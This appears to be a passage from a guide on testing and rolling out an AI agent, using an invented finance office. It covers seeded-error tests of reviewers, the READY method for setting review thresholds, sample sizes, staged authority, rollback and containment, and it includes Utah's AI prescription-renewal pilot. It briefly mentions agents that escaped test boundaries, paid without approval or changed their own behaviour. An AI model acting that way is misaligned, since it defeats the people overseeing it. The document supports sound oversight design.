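The tests may show that clerks miss wrong bank accounts because the approval screen hides them. The technician then designs a new screen, and the office has to find out whether it is better. Comparing the old screen in March with the new one in April would be unreliable, because the invoices, the workload and the clerks' experience would also have changed.

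Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a fairer design to compare two screens for checking Magentic-UI's work. Their new screen listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used both screens, and half of the answers they checked on each were wrong. The researchers counterbalanced the study by varying which screen people used first and which tasks appeared on each, so that practice or easier tasks would not favour either screen.

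The invented office can do the same with two sets of 40 invoices, each containing the same number and kinds of seeded errors:

| Number of clerks | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Old screen, set 1 | New screen, set 2 |
| 1 | Old screen, set 2 | New screen, set 1 |
| 1 | New screen, set 2 | Old screen, set 1 |
| 2 | New screen, set 1 | Old screen, set 2 |

Three clerks start with each screen, and three use each combination of set and screen. The office compares the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the time per invoice. It should also ask clerks how confident they are, because of what happened in the Magentic-UI study.

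In that study, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy barely changed. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old. With 12 participants, these differences are uncertain. The combination is still worrying, because an office that measured only speed and satisfaction would have chosen the new screen without noticing that people were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

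A test with six clerks can detect only a large difference. If the results are close, the office should look at where each clerk went wrong and improve the new screen before testing it again. A screen that saves time without lowering the hit rate may be worth having, as long as clerks don't check less because of it.

### When mistakes are rare

The main objection to seeded errors is that they may change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. People look harder when they keep finding mistakes. If one payment in ten has a seeded error, clerks will learn to expect them and may catch a much larger share of errors than they would in ordinary work.

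Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though adjusting for difficulty did not remove the gap. Across all tasks, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

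In the invented office, the objection matters most for rare mistakes. The agent gets about one payment in ten wrong, so clerks will see plenty of ordinary mistakes without the auditor seeding any. But it might send a payment to the wrong bank account only once in 1,000. A test with frequent seeded errors would be most misleading about these mistakes, which are also the most expensive to miss.

The office can reduce the problem by planting few errors. If it plants two wrong bank accounts among each week's 1,000 payments, clerks will encounter about three a week instead of one, which is still rare. But the office will collect only eight or nine results a month, so it would need many months to measure precisely what share of planted errors clerks catch. A large company could instead plant one error for each of many employees, as Anthropic did with its testers.

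Frequent seeding is still useful as a first test. If clerks catch only half of the wrong accounts when one payment in ten has one, the office already knows it has a problem and can improve the screen. If clerks catch nearly all the wrong accounts, the office should repeat the test at a low rate before relying on the result. It could also compare several rates to see how steeply detection falls as mistakes become rarer.

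Another answer is to keep seeding errors after launch. If seeded errors keep clerks alert, the hit rate measured with them would then apply to real work. The office would have to keep paying for the seeding, and would need to repeat the test if it ever stopped seeding.

Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. She cites a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. The office can avoid giving the agent a worse reputation than it deserves by identifying each seeded error soon after the clerk's decision. It should also watch the false-alarm rate, which would probably rise if clerks began to distrust everything.

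### What to tell the staff

The office should tell its clerks that it is planting errors. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the experiment measured. This was reasonable for people hired for a study. Clerks, however, depend on the office for their living and cannot easily refuse to take part. If they discover a secret test, they may conclude that their manager is looking for someone to dismiss.

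Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may later use the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If clerks' pay depended on catching seeded errors, they would soon learn to recognise the auditor's style, and might become very good at finding her errors without getting any better at finding the agent's.

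Before the trial, the office should tell clerks what kinds of errors it will plant and for how long, who will see each person's results, and what will happen if somebody misses an error. It need not say when the errors will appear. The announcement will make clerks more careful at first, so the auditor can plant errors for several weeks before she starts counting, though clerks may still be somewhat more careful than usual.

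The auditor should keep the clerks' names and give the manager only the total for each type of error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. The office should also check whether the screen or the workload contributed, especially if several clerks miss the same error.

Clerks should also see their own results, which may help them improve. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing their results, though some of the gain may have come from practice. If a clerk approves an £8,000 payment to a fraudster invented for the test, the auditor should tell her in private within a few minutes, so that she doesn't spend the afternoon thinking the money has gone.

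## How many cases to run and how much human review to require

Seeded errors show how often the clerks catch the agent's mistakes. The hypothetical finance office still has to decide which invoices clerks should check and how many results it needs before it can trust its figures. Having clerks check every invoice uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save, and people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

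In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues published READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a method for deciding how much review an agent needs.

### How READY works

The organisation first defines what counts as correct work, how reliable the work must be, and which oversight policies it would consider. An oversight policy sets which of the agent's outputs or actions a person reviews, approves or takes over. In the simplest kind, a person reviews every finished case where the agent's stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

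The evaluator then runs the agent on representative cases and records whether each answer was right and how confident the agent was. Using half of the cases, the evaluator calculates the results for each possible confidence threshold and picks the cheapest one that meets the target. Running the agent costs the same at every threshold, so if every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person.

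Next, the evaluator freezes the threshold and tests it on the other half of the cases. This second test is needed because the best of 30 thresholds tried on the same cases owes part of its score to luck. Chatrath and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing thresholds that beat the target by five percentage points on the first half. Over a range of targets, 95% of the frozen thresholds then met the target on the second half, compared with 46% without the margin.

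A policy passes only if the lower confidence bound on its score for the new cases reaches the target. This bound is a cautious estimate that allows for luck. If the policy fails, the evaluator must use new cases to test it again with an adjusted threshold.

The calculation behind all this is short:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

The reliability of the joint system, R, is the share of all cases that end up right. The system accepts a share c of cases without review, with accuracy a, and sends the rest to human review. The review success rate, h, is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. R is therefore a weighted average of a and h, given by R = ca + (1 − c)h. If both a and h are below the target, no threshold can raise R to the target.

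This works even if the agent's stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as it is lower for the answers the agent gets wrong than for those it gets right. An agent that reports 99% confidence on average but is right only 80% of the time can still be useful if it meets that condition.

### Sixteen systems and 750 medical cases

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 agent systems, each combining an AI model with the software that runs it. The systems answered 750 questions about hospital patients' records, 375 for choosing the threshold and 375 for the final test. The target was 76%.

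On the first half, a system using GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without help, and one using Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet the target, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The second needed less review because Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, this separation had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a buyer cannot infer one from the other.

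GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%, so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels in the first half, and none gave a suitable threshold. It met the target only by sending every case to a person, which defeats the purpose of using an agent. An office could spot this problem early by counting the confidence levels its own agent uses.

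The main weakness of the study is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Since the agents' confident answers were right less often than that, no policy could exceed 90% reliability. Xue, Chatrath and Zhu explain in *Introducing READY* that once the target reached about 85%, every system needed a person to review nearly every case. None of the systems could have met the finance office's target of 95%.

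The gap between the two similar systems also depends heavily on this assumption:

| Assumed review success rate | Cases reviewed, GPT-5.4 | Cases reviewed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but the gap is 27 percentage points when reviewers are right 80% of the time. An office that has not measured its reviewers' accuracy therefore cannot tell how much review a better confidence signal would save.

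The amount of human review needed also depends on how success is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues also required the agent to avoid serious faults in how it investigated a case, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%. Two systems that had needed review for about 38% of cases at the 76% target now needed it for all of them.

The cases also raise doubts. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI models set most of the reference answers. The models agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183, and gave three different answers on 11. Clinicians decided those 11 and checked a sample of the rest. But two of the three models were among the 16 systems in the READY study, and may have scored well partly because they had helped to set the answers. The cases also deliberately include many with missing or conflicting evidence, so a real hospital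 might need a different amount of review.

Scale AI, which employs the lead authors, sells evaluation services to AI developers and benefits if customers conclude that ordinary benchmarks are not enough. *Introducing READY* says that identical scores can lead to "opposite deployment verdicts", but both systems in its example, the pair above, passed. The formula is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on who published it. The percentages are more open to doubt until somebody outside the company repeats the study with real reviewers.

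### How good the clerks have to be

The invented office's plan has a clerk approve every payment, so c is 0 and the result depends only on h. To let clerks check fewer invoices later, the office would first have to change its approval rule, because the plan stops the trial if any payment leaves without approval. But it can do the calculation for fewer checks without any risk, using results from the shadow run.

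In the shadow run, the agent was right on about 900 of the week's 1,000 invoices, and the target is the 95% that the clerks already achieve. Suppose the agent was right on 679 of the 700 invoices it was most confident about, or 97%. To get 950 invoices right altogether, the office needs another 271 from the remaining 300:

h = (0.95 − 0.70 × 0.97) / 0.30 ≈ 0.903

The agent was already right on 221 of the 300 invoices, or about 74%. The clerks therefore have to correct 50 of its 79 mistakes, about 63% rather than 90%, provided that they introduce no new errors.

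The office can do the same for other thresholds, as READY does. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Invoices reviewed each week | Accuracy of those not reviewed | Agent's mistakes that reach a clerk | Share the clerks must correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 98.4% | 92 | 54% |
| 300 | 97.0% | 79 | 63% |
| 200 | 95.5% | 64 | 78% |
| 100 | 93.0% | 37 | Impossible |

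The clerks must correct 50 mistakes however many invoices they review, but reviewing fewer invoices gives them fewer mistakes to find. If they catch 70% of the mistakes that reach them, the cheapest choice in the table is to review 300 invoices. Reviewing 100 would not be enough even if they caught every mistake, because only 37 would reach them.

Clerks can also spoil correct work. As in the seeded-error tests, a good payment that a clerk rejects goes out late and counts as wrong. If p is the agent's accuracy on the reviewed invoices, d the clerks' hit rate and f their false-alarm rate, then:

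h = p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·d

With 300 invoices reviewed, the hit rate the office needs rises quickly:

| False-alarm rate | Good payments rejected each week | Hit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 63% |
| 2% | about 4 | 69% |
| 5% | about 11 | 77% |
| 10% | about 22 | 91% |

If the clerks rejected more than about 13% of the good payments, the office would miss its target even if they caught every mistake. If they catch 70% of the mistakes, they can reject only about five good payments a week and still meet the target.

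Chatrath and colleagues warn that the hit rate, h, may change with the threshold, because the cases an agent is least sure about are often the hardest for people too. A clerk who easily spots a wrong total on a stationery bill may do less well with a disputed building contract, so the office should measure h on the kind of invoices it would send for review.

### How many seeded errors to use

Suppose the office plants 50 errors among those invoices and the clerks catch 35, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 56% to 81%, so the clerks' real hit rate could easily be below the 63% they need.

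If the clerks caught errors at the same rate in a larger test, the office would need about 200 seeded errors to rule this out. Catching 140 of 200 gives an interval from just over 63% to 76%. But if the clerks' true hit rate is 70%, they have only about an even chance of catching 140 or more. To have an 80% chance of ruling it out, the office would need about 400 seeded errors.

Improving the approval screen first would be cheaper. If clerks then caught 32 of 40 errors, or 80%, the lower end of the interval would be about 65%, and the office would need no more tests. The number of tests needed depends mostly on how far the clerks' catch rate exceeds the requirement. All these results may still overstate how many errors the clerks would normally catch, since people look harder when they keep finding planted mistakes.

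The office could instead measure h directly by having the auditor check invoices after the clerks have reviewed them. If the true hit rate were 70% and there were no false alarms, h would be about 92%, only slightly above the 90.3% the office needs. The auditor would have to check about 1,100 invoices to tell the two values apart, taking about 180 hours at ten minutes per invoice. Seeding is more efficient because every planted error tests detection.

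For small tests, the office should avoid the textbook formula that adds and subtracts roughly two standard errors. If an agent gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. An exact calculation puts the lower bound at about 86%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such shortcuts with fewer than a few hundred cases. One of its examples is a 20-question test of agents' tool use.

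### Allowing for doubt about the agent

The agent's 97% accuracy on the unreviewed invoices is also an estimate, and it matters more than the clerks' hit rate, h, because it covers 70% of the work. If the agent's true accuracy is one percentage point lower, h has to be more than two points higher to compensate.

Suppose the auditor has checked 700 of the agent's confident answers over several weeks and found 679 correct. The lower confidence bound on the agent's accuracy is then about 95.7%. If its true accuracy were that low, h would have to be 0.934 and the clerks would have to catch about 75% of the mistakes, so even catching 140 of 200 seeded errors (70%) would not be enough.

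The office could respond by sending 500 invoices for review instead of 300. If the agent is right on 492 of the other 500, the same cautious calculation requires a hit rate of about 61%, and a result of 140 out of 200 would support that, assuming no false alarms. The office would be reviewing 200 more invoices a week because of uncertainty, and might be able to reduce that number once it has more results.

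In the published study, READY uses a lower bound for the agent's accuracy but takes the reviewers' 90% as given. Chatrath and colleagues say an organisation that has estimated h from its own tests should use a lower bound for h too.

### Testing the whole arrangement

The formula predicts how the agent and the clerks will perform together, but the office still has to check the prediction in the supervised live run, which can take many invoices. With 300 invoices reviewed, a 70% hit rate and no false alarms, the formula predicts that 95.5% of invoices will be right. The office would need to check about 10,000 invoices to have a good chance of showing that the true figure is above 95%.

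A larger margin makes the test much easier. The figures below are for an 80% chance that the lower confidence bound will reach 95%:

| True accuracy of agent and clerks together | Invoices to check | Auditor's time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | about 2,800 | 470 hours |
| 97% | about 700 | 120 hours |
| 98% | about 300 | 50 hours |

The office's plan requires at least 95% of invoices to be correct but doesn't specify whether this applies to the score itself or to its lower bound. The office should decide before the run. A joint system that only matches the clerks' present accuracy would fail the lower-bound test about 95% of the time. If the office would be satisfied with equal quality, it could require a score of 95% and a lower bound of, say, 93%. Passing would support a weaker claim, but the office would know how much accuracy it might be giving up.

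The office also needs one set of invoices for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. Chatrath and colleagues divided their cases at random. An office would do better to choose the threshold on invoices from earlier weeks and test it on later ones, because the agent will always handle invoices that arrive after the threshold is set.

### Severe errors

Statistics help least with the most serious mistakes. If the office checks 300 invoices and finds no severe error, the true rate could still be about 1%. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n after n cases without one. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no severe error in 300 invoices is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

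The same rule applies to false alarms. If clerks reject none of 100 good payments, their false-alarm rate could still be 3%, which is more than the office can tolerate at a hit rate of 70%.

To show that severe errors occur no more than once in 1,000 invoices, the office would need to process 3,000 without a severe error. If it finds one, it needs about 4,700 invoices in total, and if it finds two, about 6,300. If the agent and clerks together make one severe error per 1,000 invoices, as the clerks do now, they have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without one. If they make one per 10,000, they will still make at least one severe error in 3,000 invoices about a quarter of the time.

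The auditor can check an invoice for severe errors in less than ten minutes, because she only has to compare the bank account with the supplier's record and look for duplicate payments. Software can do much of this. The office could therefore check every payment for severe errors and only a sample of payments for other errors.

The office should also check how often chance alone would trigger its stopping conditions. Under the plan, the trial stops after two severe errors in one week. At the present rate of one severe error per 1,000 invoices, this would happen in about 26% of weeks if the trial covered all 1,000 weekly invoices, and in about 2% if it covered 200. The condition is therefore sensible for a small trial but too sensitive for a full one.

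An organisation using READY can set a separate limit on severe failures, or on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Chatrath and colleagues admit that such estimates can be weak, since the worst 1% of 375 cases is only about four. They recommend reporting that the evidence is insufficient rather than relaxing the limit. The office may do better to make some severe errors impossible, for example by having the payment software refuse any account that is not in the supplier's record.

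### Rare situations

A trial can also miss a problem because the situation that causes it never comes up. If a situation occurs in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n cases is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of invoices come with a credit note, the office needs 149 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one credit note. For the same chance of seeing a situation that occurs once in 1,000 invoices, it needs about 3,000.

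One credit note is too few to judge how well the agent handles them. The office needs about 460 invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least five, and five would still be too few to estimate an error rate. If credit notes matter, the office can test the agent on 50 old ones, as with the foreign tax invoices. It should report that result separately, because adding the 50 to the ordinary invoices would make credit notes look far more common than they are.

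The formula also assumes that credit notes arrive at random. But a supplier may send all of its credit notes at the end of the quarter, so the office could process thousands of invoices before seeing one.

### When 300 cases are really 80

All the sample sizes above assume that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of another. In a real office, results are often not independent.

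Repeated runs are the clearest example of cases that are not independent. Ten runs on one badly scanned invoice may all go wrong for the same reason. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that accounting for this dependence can more than triple the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, tripling it gives the office the same precision as a ninth as many independent cases.

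Invoices from one supplier are not independent either. They usually have the same layout, tax treatment and delivery arrangements, so an agent that misreads one is likely to misread the next. For groups of equal size, statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as:

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the office checks 300 invoices, 15 from each of 20 suppliers, and ρ is 0.2. The 300 invoices give about as much information as 79 independent ones. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the severe error rate at nearly 4% instead of 1%.

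The simplest remedy is to take a few invoices from many suppliers. If the office already has its results, it can calculate the interval by resampling whole suppliers. A computer draws 20 suppliers at random from the 20 in the test, with repeats allowed, and calculates the accuracy on all their invoices. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. Drawing single invoices instead would not account for the possibility that most of the mistakes come from two suppliers.

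Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating the bounds by customer, patient or site where cases fall into such groups. Their own test does not fully follow this advice, because its 750 cases consist of 25 types of question, each asked about 30 patients, but the lower bounds treat all 375 test cases as independent. This is reasonable if a hospital wants to ask the same 25 types of question about new patients. The bounds are probably too optimistic for new types of question, because the study offers only 25 examples of how accuracy varies between types.

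The same applies to the clerks. The 200 seeded errors go to only six people, and one of them may account for half the misses. If the office wants to know how well these six clerks work now, it can divide the errors equally among them and calculate one hit rate. It cannot apply that rate with the same confidence to a clerk it hires next year, because it has tested only six people, however many errors each of them saw.

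## Giving the agent live authority in stages

So far, most of the invented finance office's figures come from trials in which a mistake does little harm. Once the agent handles real payments, a mistake can send money to a stranger. The office can limit the damage by giving the agent little authority at first and adding more as results come in.

### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level, the agent only recommends. It tells the clerk that an invoice looks correct, and she enters the payment herself. At the next level, the agent prepares the payment, and the clerk checks and sends it. The office proposes using this second level for all 1,000 invoices a week.

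An agent that acts after approval sends the payment itself once a clerk agrees. The clerk may hardly notice the change, since she clicks a button either way, but the agent now has permission to pay. If the software that makes it wait for her approval fails, the agent can send money without anyone's consent. At the highest level, the agent acts within limits, paying certain invoices without approval and passing the rest to a clerk.

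Huo and colleagues advise organisations to sort an agent's decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards, and those the agent makes alone. Reviewing afterwards protects an organisation only if the action can still be undone. For example, a clerk who checks the morning's payments in the afternoon can probably recover a mistaken payment from a regular supplier, but not from a fraudster.

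The same agent can have different levels of authority for different actions. It might file delivery notes on its own, make payments after approval, and only recommend changes to a supplier's bank details. A commentary on pilot agreements published by Mondaq, a website for legal articles, advises specifying which actions an agent may recommend, initiate or complete, and any monetary limits. In its example, a purchasing agent may draft orders below a certain amount but not approve or send them.

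### Users, cases and sums

The office also has to choose which clerks use the agent, which invoices it handles and how much money it can move. These choices are separate from the agent's level of authority. An agent that only recommends could safely see every invoice, while one that pays invoices on its own might start with a single stationery supplier.

A limit on each payment isn't enough, because an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. With a £500 limit, an agent that misreads 40 invoices in a morning could pay just under £500 on each and send out nearly £20,000 without breaking the limit. The office also needs a limit on the daily total, and perhaps on the total for each supplier. It should have the payment software or the bank enforce these limits rather than rely on the agent's instructions.

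Good results with small invoices are weak evidence of how the agent will handle large ones. A £60,000 building invoice may involve part payments and money held back until the work is finished, unlike an invoice for a box of printer paper. The office should treat a higher limit as a new step that needs its own evidence.

The organisation should change one thing at a time as it expands the agent's authority. If it adds two departments and lets the agent make payments in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in mistakes.

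### Steps for the invented office

The office could proceed like this:

| Step | Invoices and sums | Conditions for starting | Shortest observation period | Go back if | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Two clerks; 200 invoices a week from regular suppliers, each under £500 | The office has corrected every known fault that could cause a severe error | Two weeks | Fewer than 90% of invoices are correct in either week | Switch off the recommendations |
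| Prepare, first group | The same 200 a week | Clerks catch enough seeded errors; somebody has tried the stop control | Five weeks, with a month-end | Fewer than 90% are correct in any week | Delete unsent payments and enter them by hand |
| Prepare, whole office | All six clerks; all 1,000 invoices | At least 95% correct in the first group | Seven weeks, with two month-ends and a week with only four clerks | Fewer than 90% are correct in a weekly sample of 200 | The agent keeps the first group; clerks do the other 800 by hand |
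| Act after approval | Payments up to £5,000; clerks still send larger ones | Attempts to pay without approval fail in the copy of the payment system | Four weeks | A payment leaves without approval | Withdraw the agent's permission to pay |
| Act within limits | The original 200 a week; at most £8,000 a day | A new approval rule; 3,000 such payments prepared without a severe error | Three months, with a check of every payment the next morning | One severe error occurs | Require approval again; ask the bank to recall wrong payments |

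The stopping conditions in the office's plan still apply, with two changes. Stopping after two severe errors in a week would halt the trial too often once it covers all 1,000 invoices, so the office could raise the number to four. At the present rate of one severe error per 1,000 invoices, chance alone would then stop the trial in about 2% of weeks, the same as when it covered 200 invoices and stopped after two errors. At the last step, the office must also exempt the agent's small payments from the rule that every payment needs approval.

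The 90% limit is deliberately lower than the 95% pass mark. If the true figure is 95%, a weekly sample of 200 will fall below 90% only about once in a thousand weeks, so a result that low probably means something has gone wrong. The office still uses the pass mark to decide whether to advance.

Before the agent makes payments alone, the office must count the severe errors in the payments the agent prepared, including errors the clerks caught. A record of 3,000 correct payments could otherwise be due to the clerks' checks, which will stop once the agent pays alone. The three middle steps last 16 weeks and produce about 3,200 payments that count towards this test. The agent may well fail, in which case the office can keep having clerks approve payments and still save some time.

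Mondaq's commentary also warns that a pilot should not turn into deployment automatically. The office should therefore set a date at the end of each observation period for a named person to decide whether to advance, stay, go back or end the trial. Without a date, the trial becomes the normal way of working because nobody has stopped it.

### Rollback

The office has to be able to roll back at every step, usually to the previous one. It should test this on a quiet Wednesday. The technician withdraws the agent's latest permission at noon, the clerks handle the afternoon's invoices as they did before the agent had that permission, and the auditor checks the next morning for lost invoices and double payments. If the clerks need until Friday to sort out 200 invoices, the office is not ready to give the agent 1,000.

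The test may also show that the office can no longer return to its earlier way of working. If two of the six clerks have moved to other jobs, the remaining four cannot process 1,000 invoices by hand. The office should therefore keep all six clerks in their current jobs until the agent has prepared all the office's invoices for the full seven weeks. It should also keep paying for the old software.

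Huo and colleagues suggest trying to rescue a failed task before rolling it back, for example by asking the agent to reflect on its mistake and try again. Retrying is reasonable when the agent has failed to find an order, but dangerous when a payment seems to have failed for no clear reason, because the bank may have paid and only the confirmation was lost. The agent should then stop and let a clerk check the bank's record. The technician can also give each invoice a unique payment reference and set the payment software to block its reuse.

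### Small groups, random splits and staggered starts

A small first group is useful for finding faults while their effects are limited, but it provides poor evidence that the agent improves the work. If the time per invoice falls from ten minutes to eight, the reason could be that the two clerks are the most enthusiastic, that their invoices are easier than average, or that March was quieter than February.

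A random split deals with most of this problem. When the agent starts on the whole office's invoices, a computer could randomly assign half the suppliers to the agent and half to the clerks alone for several weeks. It should assign suppliers rather than invoices, because suppliers sometimes send the same invoice twice. If one copy went to the agent and the other to a clerk working without it, the office might pay both. However, invoices from one supplier tend to go right or wrong together, so the office learns less from each invoice.

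Even if every invoice were independent, the office would need about 2,200 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% correct to 93%. It processes that many in less than five weeks, but the auditor would need more than 700 hours to check them at ten minutes each. Processing time would be much easier to compare, because the software records it.

The two halves can also affect each other. If the agent saves a clerk an hour, she may take more care over the invoices she handles without it. Both halves then improve, and the comparison understates the agent's benefit.

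A staggered start suits a larger company with several finance teams. For example, four teams could start using the agent a month apart, in random order. The company compares each team with its own earlier results and with the teams still waiting, so it won't blame the agent for a difficult month-end that affected every team. Every team eventually gets the agent, which may make the wait easier to accept.

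With only four teams, however, the evidence is weak. They can start in only 24 different orders, so a test based on the random order can never give a p-value below 1 in 24, or about 4%. The last team will also have spent three months hearing about the agent's mistakes, and may be using a newer version. The company should at least keep the version fixed until every team has started.

### When to test again

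A trial's results apply to the agent, tools and staff that took part. After a change, the office can repeat the tests that the change might affect:

| Change | What might go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | Mistakes on invoices that the old model handled well | Old invoices with known answers, a week's shadow run and the seeded-error test; then restart with the first group |
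| New instructions in the agent's prompt | A correction for credit notes spoils foreign invoices | Old invoices; a shadow run if many answers change |
| A new tool or permission | The agent can take an action that nobody has tested | Attempts to exceed its limits; a rehearsal; a lower level of authority for that action |
| Lessons that the agent stores for itself | Its behaviour changes gradually without a new release | Old invoices every week; the auditor reads the new lessons |
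| A new clerk, or fewer clerks | Missed mistakes and longer queues | Seeded errors and a takeover test for the newcomer; a week under close observation |
| A new approval rule or screen | Requests that go to the wrong person; evidence that nobody sees | The shift-change rehearsal; a comparison with the old screen |

The auditor can keep 500 invoices from the shadow run, with her verdicts, for the "known answers" test. Running a new version of the agent on them overnight costs little. She should check which answers have changed as well as the total number correct. Suppose the old version was right on 450 and the new one is right on 460, but gets 15 wrong that the old one got right. The clerks have learnt where the old version tended to fail. If the 15 new mistakes are in places they have stopped checking, the clerks and the agent together may become less reliable even though the agent has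 improved.

Huo and colleagues are particularly concerned about agents that learn from their own past tasks. The lessons can be wrong or contradict one another, and it is unclear who should audit an agent that changes its own behaviour. The finance office's simplest option is to turn this feature off during the trial. If the agent needs the feature, a person can approve each lesson before the agent uses it.

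Vendors also change their AI systems. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool after an organisation has adopted it, and the changes get less scrutiny than the tool did at first. Mondaq's commentary recommends a contract that forbids the vendor to extend the agent's uses, access, connections or autonomy without written approval. The office should also ask for notice of every new model, because a vendor can replace the model without extending any of these.

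### Containing a live trial

A live trial can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as a small supplier who cannot pay wages because the agent sent the payment elsewhere. The office should therefore limit what the trial can affect, even when it expects the agent to work.

The agent should have its own account, with only the permissions the current step requires. An agent that recommends payments needs to read orders and invoices, but not to write to the payment system. Its permissions should expire at the end of each observation period, so that somebody has to decide to renew them.

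The agent also needs a barrier between it and the outside world. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real outside organisations through misconfigured boundaries. The finance office should block every outside address except the few the agent needs. It should also ask someone who did not build the barrier to try to get past it from the agent's account, and to try again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

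The stop control has to work quickly as well as reliably, and Mondaq's commentary recommends testing both. Suppose the agent makes a payment every 20 seconds. If the supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a problem and five more to find the right screen, the agent will have made 45 payments, worth up to £22,500 under the £500 limit. The daily limit of £8,000 would stop the agent before it reached that total, even if she were at lunch. The office should measure the delay from the first wrong payment, because most of it comes before anyone presses the stop button.

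Relying on one person to watch a screen would be dangerous because attention fades quickly. Mondaq's commentary distinguishes theoretical oversight, in which a person could stop the agent, from practical oversight, in which she also has a real chance to learn that she should. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of actions and repeated failures. The office could send these alerts to two people and have a new person take over the watch every half-hour. It should also count the alerts, because people start ignoring them when there are too many.

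Staff should know which invoices the agent handles, what it may do and how to stop it. Suppliers should know that an AI agent may process their invoices. Otherwise, a supplier may assume a clerk has read her email and wait a week for a reply that no one is planning to send. Suppliers should also have a phone number for a person who can correct a mistake.

A contract can make the provider pay for some of the damage. But as Mondaq's commentary points out, it mostly determines who pays for a failure and does not prevent one.

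### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is running a trial with patients in which an AI system is given authority in stages. Doctronic's system asks people about their medicine, symptoms, allergies and other drugs, then decides whether to renew their prescription. A state office can temporarily waive rules for trials like this. The trial's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

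The system may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The agreement lists 192 permitted medicines, including antidepressants and blood thinners, so some of these routine renewals can still cause harm.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews every decision afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. In the finance office's terms, the system moves from acting after approval to acting within limits.

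Other accounts of these stages differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so that could mean 2,250 prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them. A finance office should publish one version of its steps, because staff who have read different versions may disagree about whether a payment needed approval.

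The agreement protects patients in other ways. Before the system discusses a renewal, patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI and be told how to complain to the state. They can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. Doctronic must report every month, and either the company or the state office can end the agreement at any time.

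The main weakness is that the agreement names measures without setting pass marks. For example, it lists how often physicians agree with the system as a measure but sets no minimum. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next phase. Without a number, reasonable people could disagree about whether the same results meet that standard.

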